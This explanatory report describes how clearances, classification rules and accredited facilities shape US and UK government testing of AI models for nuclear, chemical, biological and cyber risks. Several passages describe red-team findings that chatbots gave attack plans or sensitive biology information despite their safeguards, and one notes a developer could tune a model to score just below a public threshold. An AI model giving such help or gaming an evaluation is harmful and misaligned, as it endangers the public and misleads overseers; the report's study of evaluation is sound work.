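# Security clearances and classified facilities in government testing of AI for national security risks

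## How clearances and secure facilities work

In 2024, US government nuclear weapons specialists began questioning Claude 3 Sonnet, an AI model made by Anthropic, to learn whether its answers could help someone build a bomb. Their checks are secret because even confirming that such an answer is right can give away secret information.

The specialists work for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic believed nobody had used a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) in a Top Secret environment before, and that the company did not disclose the findings. Anthropic has since explained that nuclear weapons information is so sensitive that a private company can hardly assess the risk alone. Withholding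 the findings also has a basis in law. Under a regulation in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, people with access to nuclear weapons secrets must not confirm the technical accuracy of anything in the open literature that they suspect of being such a secret. The regulation concerns published text, but confirming the accuracy of a model's answer raises the same problem.

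Governments test advanced AI models for their ability to help with nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber attacks. Some of these tests require people with security clearances, working in rooms and on computers approved for classified information. The main US rules on who may take part include a 1954 statute and a 2009 presidential order, both of which predate the models.

A government AI test starts with access to a model, preferably before the public has it. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order encouraging developers to give the government 30 days with a model before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Developers often supply a version with reduced or no safeguards, the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests, because testers learn little from a refusal about what the model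 could do without them. This is frequent practice at CAISSI, the AI testing centre at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The centre, then called CAISI, had completed more than 40 evaluations when it announced those agreements in May 2026. The testers give the model tasks, such as answering technical questions or breaking into a computer network, or an expert tries to draw out something harmful in open-ended conversation ("red teaming"). Somebody then grades the results. Software can often tell whether a break-in worked, but judging a weapons answer may take a specialist. Finally, the testers write a report for the developer, for officials, or for both.

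### US levels and the need to know

The United States classifies most of its secrets under a presidential order, Executive Order 13526, *Classified National Security Information* (Obama, 2009). The order's three levels were still in force in August 2026, according to *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) by the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises classification from within the National Archives. Information is Confidential if officials could reasonably expect a leak to damage national security, Secret if they could expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they could expect exceptionally grave damage. The official who classifies the information must be able to identify or describe the damage, and must choose the lower level when in significant doubt between two.

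A security clearance is a decision that a person may be trusted with classified information up to one of these levels. It does not entitle its holder to read everything at that level. Under Obama's order, a reader must also have signed a nondisclosure agreement and have a "need to know", which means the executive branch has separately decided that the person requires specific information to perform or assist in a lawful government function. An engineer with a Top Secret clearance for satellite work is therefore not entitled to see the results of an AI test, and an AI company cannot decide for itself that its cleared employees need to see what government testers found out about its model.

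Access to intelligence often requires separate permission on top of a clearance. Intelligence restricted in this way is called Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI). Top Secret is the highest classification level, and SCI narrows access within the existing levels, though people sometimes mistake it for a higher one. Under the 2009 order, SCI rests on the authority of the Director of National Intelligence, who heads the US intelligence community, to issue rules on access to intelligence. The order also limits when officials may create special access programs, its term for added restrictions of this general kind. Unless a statute requires such a program, officials must find that the threat to specific information is exceptional and that the normal criteria for access would not protect it.

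### The Department of Energy's separate track

Obama's order leaves Restricted Data, the category that includes nuclear weapons information, to the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The definition in the eCFR covers all data on the "design, manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", on producing special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on using that material to produce energy, except data the government has declassified or removed from the category.

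The Atomic Energy Act classifies Restricted Data from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, whereas the 2009 order covers only information that the government owns, controls or has had produced for it. The Department of Energy's *Overview of RD and FRD* (2010) explains that a document containing Restricted Data carries both a Restricted Data notice and one of the three ordinary classification levels. A document marked "Secret Restricted Data" therefore requires a different clearance from one marked only "Secret".

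The department grants two clearances of its own for this material, L and the higher Q. The Department of Energy's *Personnel Security* (2022), the internal order that governs them, sets out what each clearance opens to a holder who also has a need to know:

| Clearance | Ordinary classified information | Restricted Data |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential | Confidential | None without further approval |
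| Secret | Secret and Confidential | None without further approval |
| Top Secret | All three levels | None without further approval |
| L | Secret and Confidential | Confidential only |
| Q | All three levels | All levels |

Someone with an L clearance may read an ordinary Secret report but not a Secret report on weapon design, which requires a Q. A Q also covers ordinary Top Secret information, but a Top Secret clearance does not include a Q or an L. Employees of other agencies who need Restricted Data must obtain access through the Department of Energy's procedures.

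Someone who already holds a clearance may not need a new background investigation. The Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Security* describes an arrangement called reciprocity, under which officials can accept an active clearance from another agency once they have verified that the investigation behind it meets the standard for the clearance requested. The department still has to grant its own access, and somebody still has to establish that the person has a need to know.

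### Four approvals for one classified test

A classified AI test needs an approved person, organisation, room and computer system. Different officials give these approvals under different rules.

GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report by the auditors who work for Congress, divides the clearance process into initiation, investigation and adjudication, followed by continuous vetting for as long as the clearance lasts. The applicant fills in a long questionnaire on past homes and jobs, foreign contacts, finances, arrests and drug use. Investigators check records and, for the more demanding clearances, may interview neighbours and colleagues. The largest investigating body is the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, within the Department of Defense. An adjudicator then reviews the file and decides whether the applicant is eligible. The Director of National Intelligence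 oversees the system and sets common policy under Executive Order 13467, but an agency decides each case. GAO counted about 5.4 million people eligible for classified information or for a sensitive post as of October 2022. About 5 million of them belonged to the Department of Defense or its contractors, so a civilian science agency that wants cleared testers has a much smaller group to draw on.

Two restrictions on personal clearances matter a good deal for AI testing. First, the Department of Energy clears only US citizens aged 18 or over. A foreign researcher can at most receive a limited authorization, in rare cases where a mission urgently needs the person's unusual skills and no qualified citizen is available. Second, the department forbids its offices to seek clearances to build up a pool of cleared employees or to prepare for classified work that nobody has yet specified. Obama's order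 similarly requires agencies across the government to establish that a person needs access before starting the paperwork. So an office that only expects to need cleared AI testers later cannot get people cleared in advance.

A company or other contractor needs its own approval, called a facility clearance, which applies to the organisation rather than to a building. The legal basis is Executive Order 12829, which created the National Industrial Security Program, and that programme's operating manual, which has the force of regulation. According to the Department of Energy's *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026), the department's specialised industrial security offices grant facility clearances on behalf of the security office responsible for the site. They also rule on foreign ownership, control or influence, meaning whether a foreign investor or government could exert power over the company.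 Checking employees' backgrounds does not answer this question. A start-up whose employees all hold Top Secret clearances from earlier jobs would still need a facility clearance before it could take on classified work as a company.

Obama's order makes each agency responsible for controls that keep unauthorised people away from classified information wherever anyone uses, stores or destroys it. For intelligence, the Director of National Intelligence has that responsibility. Formal approval of a room is called accreditation, and a room or building accredited for SCI is a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility, or SCIF. Protecting a whole Department of Energy site also depends on a written security plan. A contractor's staff may draft the plan, but a designated federal employee has to approve it, and the department treats accepting the remaining risk as a federal responsibility that cannot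 be delegated.

Some people with security clearances work at sites that keep no classified material. One such site is Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a Department of Energy laboratory in California, which is unclassified and "non-possessing." According to the laboratory's *Requirements and Policies Manual*, a limited number of its staff must hold clearances for their work. They have to do the classified part of that work elsewhere.

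The computer system needs an authorization to operate. Under the 2009 order, agency heads or senior agency officials set the procedures for systems that handle classified information, and the Director of National Intelligence sets them for intelligence. The procedures must keep unauthorised people out and protect the information from alteration. Edwards (2026), in *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy*, reported that President Trump had re-established the Committee on National Security Systems and named the director of the National Security Agency as national manager for such systems, broadly the ones that carry classified, military and intelligence work. A tester may not type a classified question into a company's public website, so the AI model has to run on a system that the government has approved for classified information. Axios reported that for the 2024 nuclear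 tests, Anthropic used an existing partnership with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, to prepare Claude for government use.

Having one of the four approvals does not imply having another, because each addresses a different source of leaks: an untrustworthy employee, a compromised owner, a physically insecure space or an insecure network. The rules of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees civilian nuclear power, also treat these approvals separately. Before a company the NRC regulates can receive classified documents, the person who will read them must have a Q or L clearance and a need to know, and the company must have storage that the NRC has approved.

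A weapons scientist with a Q clearance who reviews a model's answers at an AI company's ordinary office may know at once which answers are right. But the scientist cannot explain the verdict there or write it down, because the company has no facility clearance, the meeting room is not accredited, and the laptop is not authorized for classified work.

### The UK vetting levels

The British system has fewer tracks. *Government security vetting*, an explainer by the Institute for Government, a London think tank, lists three classifications: OFFICIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET. Most government information is OFFICIAL. UK Security Vetting, a unit in the Cabinet Office, carries out all national security vetting, and each department decides which level a role requires.

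Everyone with any access to government information or property must pass the Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS), a set of basic checks on identity, right to work in the UK and criminal record.

The Counter Terrorist Check (CTC) adds a security questionnaire, a search for spent convictions (old ones that a person no longer has to declare for most purposes) and a check against the records of MI5, the domestic security service. It is for people who work close to public figures at risk, enter sensitive locations, or see information that terrorists could use. A CTC does not correspond to SECRET or TOP SECRET, and a job that requires a CTC may involve no SECRET material.

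A person needs the Security Check (SC) for regular, unsupervised access to SECRET information. It includes everything in the CTC plus a credit and financial history check. Vetting officers may also review the applicant's finances in full or look into relatives named on the questionnaire. An SC permits supervised access to TOP SECRET material, so a team can bring in an SC-cleared specialist for part of a TOP SECRET job.

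Developed Vetting (DV) is the most intensive level. Vetting officers review the applicant's finances in full, interview the applicant at length about subjects such as relationships and drug use, and speak to referees who know the applicant well. DV allows frequent, unsupervised access to TOP SECRET information and is required for any access to TOP SECRET "codeword" material, roughly the British counterpart of SCI. At every level, the assessor weighs favourable and unfavourable information against the needs of the role and considers how open the applicant has been, rather than applying a fixed list of disqualifying faults.

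Elected politicians in Britain and the US are largely exempt from vetting. British ministers may read highly classified papers without being vetted, although the civil servants who work with them on those papers must be. Members of Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee are an exception and do go through vetting, according to the Institute for Government. In the US, members of Congress can see the Department of Energy's secrets without a background investigation, but only where they have a need to know.

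## Which parts of an AI test are secret, and why

Few AI tests are entirely secret. A test of what a model knows about chemical weapons might use questions from university textbooks, an ordinary commercial computer and a published scoring method, yet produce a classified report because an analyst compared the score with an intelligence estimate. Whether testers need clearances and secure rooms therefore depends on which parts of the test they work on. Five parts can be secret separately: the questions and their answer key, the assessment of what real attackers can already do, the tools and targets, the model's output, and the results together with the threshold for concern.

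### What makes each element secret

The subject of a test question is rarely secret. The Department of Energy publishes a guide to subject areas and key words that may point to classified nuclear information, though it warns that the guide will not help readers determine what is classified. A question becomes classified when its wording states or reveals a secret, for example by mentioning a difficulty that only insiders know exists. Answer keys are secret more often than questions because they contain the facts being tested.

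Testers need information about real attackers because a test score alone does not show how dangerous a model is. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that an evaluation must measure how much risk a model adds beyond the tools an attacker already has. Testers have to specify the attacker, what that attacker can already do, which bottleneck the model removes, and how that changes, for example, the speed of an attack or the expertise it requires. They can recruit students and measure their performance if the attacker is an imagined beginner, but the best evidence about a particular terrorist group or foreign government may come from spying. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, list intelligence sources and methods among the subjects that officials may classify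 under a presidential order.

Their list also includes the vulnerabilities and capabilities of systems and installations that bear on national security, which covers many possible tools and targets. Testers can publish the layout of a company network they invented for a practice attack, but they could hardly publish a faithful copy of a military network or hacking software that an intelligence agency still uses.

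Whether a model's output can be classified depends partly on who asked for it. President Obama's 2009 order does not cover purely private information, so officials cannot use it to classify what a company's model writes for the company. When the same model answers a government tester, the answer may well count as produced for the government, and officials can then consider classifying it. Output can also contain secrets from the prompt, since a model given a classified document may repeat parts of it. A stricter rule applies to nuclear weapons information and can cover even a company's own text.

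Finally, a score reveals more alongside the threshold for concern, because the two together show which models a government considers dangerous and what it fears they can do. For cyber attacks, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs officials to set the threshold through a classified benchmarking process and share assessments with developers "as appropriate".

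Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* quotes an objection from Christopher Koopman, chief executive of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group. Koopman points out that a developer can decline to hand over a model early but cannot decline the label that follows from the benchmark, and can neither see nor contest the benchmark. This secrecy is a real drawback because developers cannot find mistakes in scoring they cannot see. But a public threshold has drawbacks too, because a developer could tune a model to score just below it and a hostile government could use it to identify models worth stealing.

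### The answer-key problem

Suppose a tester collects 100 statements about nuclear weapon design from books, magazines and internet forums. An outsider cannot tell which are right and which are wrong. A weapons scientist with a Q clearance then marks each one as right or wrong. The statements were already public, so the scientist's marks are the only new information.

The ticks and crosses are still what a would-be bomb maker lacks. If half the statements are wrong, someone who picks ten at random has less than one chance in a thousand of getting ten true ones, but with the marked sheet they can do it every time. The crosses also save the reader from spending months on a method that does not work.

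The ban on confirming secrets in published text applies to AI tests. The Department of Energy's *"No Comment" Policy on Classified Information in the Open Literature* (2014) defines a comment as any activity that would let a person without access locate classified information, or confirm that it is classified or technically accurate. Cleared employees may read, print and collect public documents that contain secrets, but they may not annotate them to show that a classified passage is accurate. If somebody does, a derivative classifier (a person trained to apply the department's classification guides) must review the annotated copy, which then needs the same protection as the secret it confirms.

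So the grading can be secret even when the model learned only from public text, because the grader's knowledge makes it secret. Answers a model gives in a private test are arguably not "open literature", but the policy mostly covers them anyway. It requires a classification review of any new document in a classified subject area that might contain classified information, even if its author took everything from the internet. A sheet of graded answers in such an area is a new document of that kind.

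Leaving the sensitive answers unmarked does not protect them. If the scientist marks 90 statements and declines to mark ten, a reader can infer where the secrets are. The Department of Energy warns employees about this and suggests that they decline to discuss the whole type of information instead. It also forbids them to assemble collections made up only of publications that contain classified information, presumably because inclusion would mark a publication as containing secrets. A list of test questions may likewise need protection before anybody has answered it, if a cleared expert chose each question because it touches on a secret.

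Publishing a model's total score reveals less about the answer key than publishing which questions it got right. Someone who learns that a model answered 62 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly does not know which 62. But anyone who can put the same questions to the same model can work out the whole key from a score of 100, by copying the model's answers, or from a score of zero, by reversing them. Scores for several models on the same public questions also narrow down the possible keys, since the correct key must be consistent with every score. Testers can reduce the risk by withholding the questions or by publishing only a broad score range.

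The problem is more serious when outsiders can't check answers for themselves. Anyone can see whether an AI model has broken into a practice computer, and a university chemist can check much ordinary laboratory advice. Hardly anyone outside a weapons programme can check a claim about nuclear weapon design, so an expert's confirmation is worth much more there.

### Compilation: when public facts become secret together

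Facts that are harmless individually can be classified when combined. For nuclear information, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) distinguishes two ways this happens. In "association", two or more unclassified facts combine into a classified statement. For example, it may be public that a certain factory makes valves and that some weapon contains a valve, while the connection between the two is secret. In "compilation", a large number of often similar unclassified items is classified as a whole because their selection, arrangement or completeness adds enough value to justify it.

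A bank of test questions is a natural candidate for classification by compilation. Each of 500 questions might come from an open textbook, but the full set shows which steps the government considers decisive and which trivial. A derivative classifier can classify such a collection only if a classification guide covers it. Otherwise, the director of the Department of Energy's Office of Classification decides. Authors may mark many classified documents paragraph by paragraph so that others can extract the unclassified parts, but the regulation prohibits this for documents classified by compilation. Testers therefore cannot use paragraph markings to select a few sample questions for publication.

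Obama's order has a similar rule for other classified information. Officials may classify a collection of unclassified items if the items together reveal an additional connection that meets the standard for secrecy. For instance, a list of hospitals and a list of software flaws may both be public, but a table showing which military hospital has which flaw could be classified.

The best-known legal dispute over combining public facts in this way dates from 1979. Zhang and Henderson recount in *AI "Born Secret"?* how the writer Howard Morland interviewed scientists and Department of Energy employees and wrote an article on the hydrogen bomb for a magazine, *The Progressive*. The government accepted that the underlying science was public but argued that the danger lay in "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another", and a judge temporarily blocked publication.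 The government dropped the case later that year after similar material appeared elsewhere, and the magazine printed the article, so no higher court ruled on the argument.

The case matters for AI because people use language models to pull scattered facts together. Even if a tester finds every sentence of an answer in public sources, the answer as a whole may still be classified.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, authors are to put classified nuclear information in a separate addendum when it is important to give the public as much information as possible. Testers could likewise publish their method and general findings while keeping the questions and graded answers in a classified annex.

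### How the domains differ

The five elements are not equally sensitive in every field. The table shows the usual position in the United States.

| Element | Nuclear | Chemical and biological | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answer key | Open for basic science; the key is often secret for weapon design | Often unclassified, though testers may withhold them to keep the test fair | Open for known software flaws; secret if the answer is a flaw the government is keeping to itself |
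| What attackers can already do | Secret where it rests on intelligence | Secret where it rests on intelligence | Secret where it rests on intelligence |
| Tools and targets | Secret if they contain weapons data | Often ordinary laboratory problems | Secret if they copy sensitive networks or include government hacking tools |
| Model's output | Can be secret from the moment it exists | Secret only if the government has a claim to it and an official classifies it | Secret only if the government has a claim to it and an official classifies it |
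| Results and threshold | Likely to be secret | Scores are often public; a comparison with real threats may not be | Scores on open tests are public; the US threshold depends on a classified benchmark |

### Nuclear: text that is "born secret"

Lawyers call the automatic classification of Restricted Data the "born secret" doctrine. Zhang and Henderson explain that it applies even to a weapon design that a student works out independently. They give the example of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public sources in 1976. The government then classified his work.

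The legal definition of Restricted Data has no exception for machine-generated data, so an AI model could produce Restricted Data that nobody gave it. Zhang and Henderson see a high chance that a court would treat such output as a communication of Restricted Data, even if the model had assembled it from public sources.

The rule is less automatic than its name suggests, because the regulation presumes that new information fitting the definition is classified only until the director of the Office of Classification makes a first decision. To classify the information, the director must find that unauthorised release could reasonably be expected to cause "undue risk to the common defense and security". The director also weighs whether knowledgeable people already know the information, whether it would help terrorists or a hostile state, and whether publication would benefit the public. The director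 cannot classify the information if there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy.

In a government test, a derivative classifier would normally compare the model's answer with existing guides. The guides are unlikely to cover everything a model might produce. When none applies, the answer goes to the Office of Classification, whose director has 30 days to decide whether existing guidance covers it. If it does not, the director has up to 90 days from receiving the answer to report a first decision, three times the 30 days of early access that Executive Order 14409 encourages developers to give. Throughout the wait, the testers must protect the answer as at least Secret Restricted Data, which an L clearance does not cover.

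A company that tests its own model without a government contract could still have its results classified. The Code of Federal Regulations allows the Department of Energy to classify privately generated information as Restricted Data, but only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can do so, in writing, and the department must then publish a notice, which need not reveal any details. Officials have rarely used this power. Secrecy News, a newsletter on government secrecy, initially reported only one case, the classification of a privately developed uranium enrichment process called SILEX, but issued a correction after the head of the Office of Classification recalled at least one other, which also involved enrichment.

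Under the statutory doctrine Zhang and Henderson describe, the company's text is secret as soon as the model produces it, but the regulation calls for a decision by one of two senior officials. A cautious company would not treat a detailed weapon design as public just because neither official had seen it. The Act's criminal penalties apply to people who communicate Restricted Data intending to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that someone will use it to do so. Zhang and Henderson note that the judge in the *Progressive* case seemed to infer "reason to believe" from the harmfulness of the information. On that reading, a developer that had publicly warned of nuclear risks from its models would struggle to claim ignorance, though the decision does not bind other courts.

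Zhang and Henderson extend the argument to model weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine its answers. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone can run the model and remove its filters. The two suggest that if those weights contain retrievable nuclear secrets, the weights might be born secret. If the company keeps the weights private and can block dangerous answers, perhaps only the answers would be. No court has endorsed this distinction, but under it, a test finding that an open-weight model contains Restricted Data could make every downloaded copy a legal problem, and nobody could recall the copies.

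Even so, a good deal of nuclear testing can take place in the open. The regulation presumes that basic physics, chemistry and engineering are unclassified, along with most information on civilian power reactors and general descriptions of how plants produce nuclear material, but that detailed weapon designs and the critical steps of material production are classified. A test can therefore begin with unclassified questions and reach classified information as the questions become more specific. The government can also share some of what cleared testers learn with AI developers. NNSA, for example, wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic.

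### Chemistry and biology: much of the work is open

Chemical and biological weapons have no equivalent of the born-secret rule. Obama's order lets officials classify information about weapons of mass destruction, but only if the government has a claim to that information. An official must also decide to classify it, so a private laboratory's questions about chemistry do not become secret automatically.

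This helps explain CAISSI's remit. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the centre the lead on unclassified evaluations of national security risks and names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, but not nuclear weapons, as examples.

The data company Scale AI announced a chemistry test called DualChem in October 2026. The test came out of a research agreement that Scale and the centre signed in February 2025. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes 600 questions on laboratory work such as molecular design, synthesis and purification. Chemists, most with advanced degrees, wrote questions that either an honest researcher or someone planning harm might ask, and reviewers with PhD-level expertise checked them. CAISI and government specialists advised on the scope and question categories.

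Scale tested more than 30 models on the questions. On average, the models answered about half the questions correctly, and the best model answered about 67 percent correctly. People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32 percent without a model and about 48 percent with one. The models often answered questions they had identified as potentially dangerous. Their danger ratings for the questions agreed only weakly with those of human experts.

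Scale published these figures but wanted to keep the questions out of models' training data. Max Fenkell, the company's head of policy, explained in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) that models learn widely distributed tests, and their scores then mean little. This is ordinary exam security, and it does not require Q clearances or an accredited room. A government-backed test can therefore be "not public" without being classified.

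DualChem also shows that open work can be slow, since 20 months passed between the agreement and the announcement. A rise from 32 to 48 percent shows that models help chemistry graduates with relevant problems, but not whether that help would bring anyone closer to a working weapon. To judge that, officials would need to know where real attempts have failed and whether the models help at those points. Some of that history is public, and some is probably in intelligence files. Fenkell told FedScoop that the government has to analyse the report and make the policy decisions.

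Biology has a larger open literature. *LLM novice uplift on dual use in silico biology tasks* (2026) reports an experiment that compared beginners who were given access to language models with beginners who were not. The tasks were computer-based, and the longest took up to 13 hours. Beginners with models were about four times as accurate. On three of the four tests that allowed the comparison, they also beat experts who had only the internet. Nearly 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. A government would want these findings, and the researchers could publish them openly. The experiment did not test laboratory work, though, and a person who can answer questions about a laboratory procedure may still fail to carry it out.

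### Cyber: secrets that expire

Much cyber testing can also be done in public. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a published benchmark, has 1,290 items drawn from 430 tasks built from software vulnerabilities. Each task has three phases: analysing the flaw, writing code that proves it exists, and writing code that exploits it. The researchers score how much each response reduces the work left for an attacker and, for some tasks, run the model's code to see whether it works. They found that current models do not distinguish well enough between low-risk and high-risk requests. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also publishes results from attacks on simulated networks.

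One of the three main ways secrets enter cyber testing is that testers may use a vulnerability the software's maker does not know about. An intelligence agency might be keeping such a flaw for its own operations, and the answer key for a test built on it would contain the flaw. Even if a model found the flaw unaided, the tester would still reveal that the agency knew about it by marking the answer correct.

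Unpublished software flaws are tempting test material because published ones may appear in a model's training data. They give a cleaner measure of whether a model can discover something new. Models can now also find such flaws themselves, and Breaking Defense reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos can discover thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software. A test that uses public software and uncleared staff can therefore produce a list of flaws that would be dangerous to release. The list is not automatically classified, but the testers have to keep it confidential until the software makers have fixed the flaws.

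Second, a test may need the details of a real network. A simulated attack on an invented company gives officials only limited evidence of whether a model could disable a particular military system. But the more closely the practice network matches the real one, the more an attacker could learn from it about where to strike.

The third source is intelligence on adversaries. A test can measure how long a model takes to break into a network, but whether that matters depends on how quickly foreign hackers can already do it with their own tools. A government may know this only because it has been watching them, and publishing the comparison could show them how they were watched.

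Cyber secrets don't last as long as nuclear ones. Once a software maker has released a fix for a flaw and users have installed the fix, the flaw loses most of its value and can go into a public benchmark. The Code of Federal Regulations exempts Restricted Data from automatic declassification, so a nuclear answer key written today may still be secret decades from now.

### Does useful testing need secrets at all?

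DualChem, the biology experiment and *CyberDualEval* make a fair case that most useful testing needs no secrets. *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) adds support. It reports that federal investigators developed detailed attack plans with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok despite the models' safeguards, and the public could learn of that failure without seeing the plans. Outside researchers can also repeat open tests and find errors.

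A more radical version of this view is that guarding the information may achieve little. Morland and Phillips both reached sensitive conclusions from public material long before language models existed, and ordinary people may soon be able to do the same with a chatbot. Zhang and Henderson raise this possibility and suggest that governments might do better to intervene at later stages. Phillips drew a similar lesson in the 1970s and called for stronger safeguards on the manufacture and use of plutonium.

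Open testing can answer a large share of the questions that governments ask. Without classified information, testers can compare models, check whether safeguards work and measure how much beginners gain from using a model. They can often clear a weak model too. If it fails basic chemistry, they can conclude that it will not help a chemist build a weapon.

The case for open testing fails when grading an answer itself confirms a secret, as in nuclear weapon design. An uncleared tester can record a model's answers but cannot reliably find out whether they are right. The case also fails when officials want to know whether a model would help skilled attackers rather than beginners. A state weapons programme already has everything in the textbooks, so a model would help it only by supplying something that textbooks lack, which an open test is unlikely to detect.

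This second weakness becomes more serious as models improve. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used item response theory, a statistical method that jointly estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability. They found that many tasks in existing biology benchmarks no longer yield useful information about models, and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real-world risk. Open tests can still serve as a first filter, so that cleared experts examine only the models that pass. But as more models pass, the filter saves those experts less work, and the harder questions that replace the old ones are more likely to involve secret information.

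## US agencies with cleared testers and secure facilities

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has more published agreements to test unreleased AI models than any other US office, but it leads only unclassified tests. Two other agencies, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) and the National Security Agency (NSA), handle classified information every day. The NSA, part of the Department of Defense (called the Department of War in recent presidential documents), breaks codes, intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defends civilian government networks and advises the operators of essential services such as power and water. Public information about the four agencies' cleared testers and secure rooms is incomplete, and President Trump changed the division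 of work between them twice in the first week of June 2026.

### The 2024 division of labour

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25, set out which agencies should test AI for which national security risks. President Trump has since rescinded it, but CAISI's mandate still follows its outline.

Biden gave the Commerce Department the lead on voluntary, unclassified testing of AI models before release, through what was then the US AI Safety Institute. The institute would test for risks from cyber attacks, biological and chemical weapons, and models' ability to act on their own. The Department of Energy would handle nuclear risk, even in unclassified tests. Other agencies would add classified tests in their own fields.

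The NSA's AI Security Center had 120 days to develop fast classified tests of whether a model could speed up cyber attacks. NNSA had the same deadline to develop tests for nuclear and radiological risks. It needed computers that could run both classified and unclassified tests, including some that used Restricted Data. It also had to write automated tests, give experts a way to question a model directly, and work out the technical and legal means of bringing a company's model into its facilities. CISA's job was to apply the institute's guidance to critical infrastructure, and it had no classified tests to run.

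Classified testing of AI for chemical and biological weapons risks was further off. The Department of Energy, the Department of Homeland Security and the institute had 210 days to draw up a roadmap, and the Department of Energy had 270 days to start a pilot project with suitable facilities. The roadmap had to address, among other things, how to keep anyone from mistaking the tests for work on offensive weapons.

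Biden also required the agencies doing classified tests to send the institute their results within 30 days, as far as the rules on classified information allowed. If an agency found that a model could seriously harm public safety, the agency was to tell the developer mainly through the institute.

### CAISSI: unclassified lead, classified access

CAISSI is the renamed institute. According to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, it is a research unit that reports directly to the NIST director, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan gave it seventeen tasks, including national security evaluations.

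NIST's mission statement for the centre seems to conflict with the centre's agreements with developers. The statement gives the centre the lead on "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may threaten national security. But when NIST announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, it said they "support testing in classified environments".

The mission statement's limit to unclassified evaluations is compatible with the agreements on classified testing, because the limit applies only to evaluations that CAISI leads. A separate item in the statement has the centre coordinate with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and with the intelligence agencies to develop evaluation methods and conduct evaluations. NIST does not restrict that item to unclassified work. CAISI therefore runs the unclassified tests itself, and the agreements allow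 a developer's model to go into a classified setting, where another agency may be in charge.

Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that the models "will be tested in classified environments". NIST's wording is weaker, because an agreement can support classified testing before any has taken place. NIST did not identify the building, the computer system or the agency that would run the tests. Neither the mission statement nor the announcement mentions the centre having its own accredited room.

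With these three companies, CAISI had agreements with five of the leading American developers. A Commerce spokesperson told Axios that the 2024 partnerships with the other two, Anthropic and OpenAI, were continuing under updated memoranda (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*).

The figure of more than 40 completed evaluations comes from the same NIST announcement and includes tests of advanced models that were unreleased at the time. NIST did not break the number down by subject or developer, or state how many evaluations involved classified information. The agreements cover assessments both before and after release, so the figure can't be read as a count of pre-release tests or of classified ones.

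CAISI can do some of its work without an agreement with the developer. It has assessed Chinese models, including GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai released in June 2026, and models from DeepSeek.

#### The centre's staff and money

The best public evidence that CAISI wants cleared staff is a NIST job advertisement for a specialist in offensive hacking. Applicants needed a current Top Secret clearance with access to SCI. The specialist would compare what AI models do with the methods of real adversaries and brief senior officials across the government. NIST used a fast hiring procedure reserved for occupations in which it has a severe shortage of candidates.

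The requirement for a "current" clearance rules out most people who have spent their careers at AI companies or universities, but it means the centre does not have to wait for a new clearance. One advertisement does not show how many cleared testers the centre employs, and NIST's descriptions of the centre give no total.

CAISI is small. It accounts for $10 million of NIST's latest $1.85 billion budget, according to a letter to House appropriators published by the advocacy group ARI (2026). IFP, a Washington think tank, argues that the government could give the centre adequate capacity for about the price of one F-35A fighter jet. NIST has requested another $17 million for AI in fiscal year 2027, partly to expand the centre, but the same budget request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes overall.

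Its leadership has been unsettled too. According to Axios, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, was reportedly pushed out as director after four days, and Chris Fall then took over.

### How the TRAINS Taskforce connects open and secret testing

A centre with little secure capacity of its own can still reach cleared experts through the TRAINS Taskforce, short for Testing Risks of AI for National Security. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* dates its founding to November 2024, with the institute in the chair. The first members were:

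- the Department of Defense, including the NSA and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which promotes the military's use of AI
- ten national laboratories, along with the Department of Energy itself
- CISA and its parent department, Homeland Security
- the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency.

By May 2026, the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies. Its subjects include nuclear, chemical and biological security, cyber attacks, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities, a much wider range than the examples in CAISI's mission statement.

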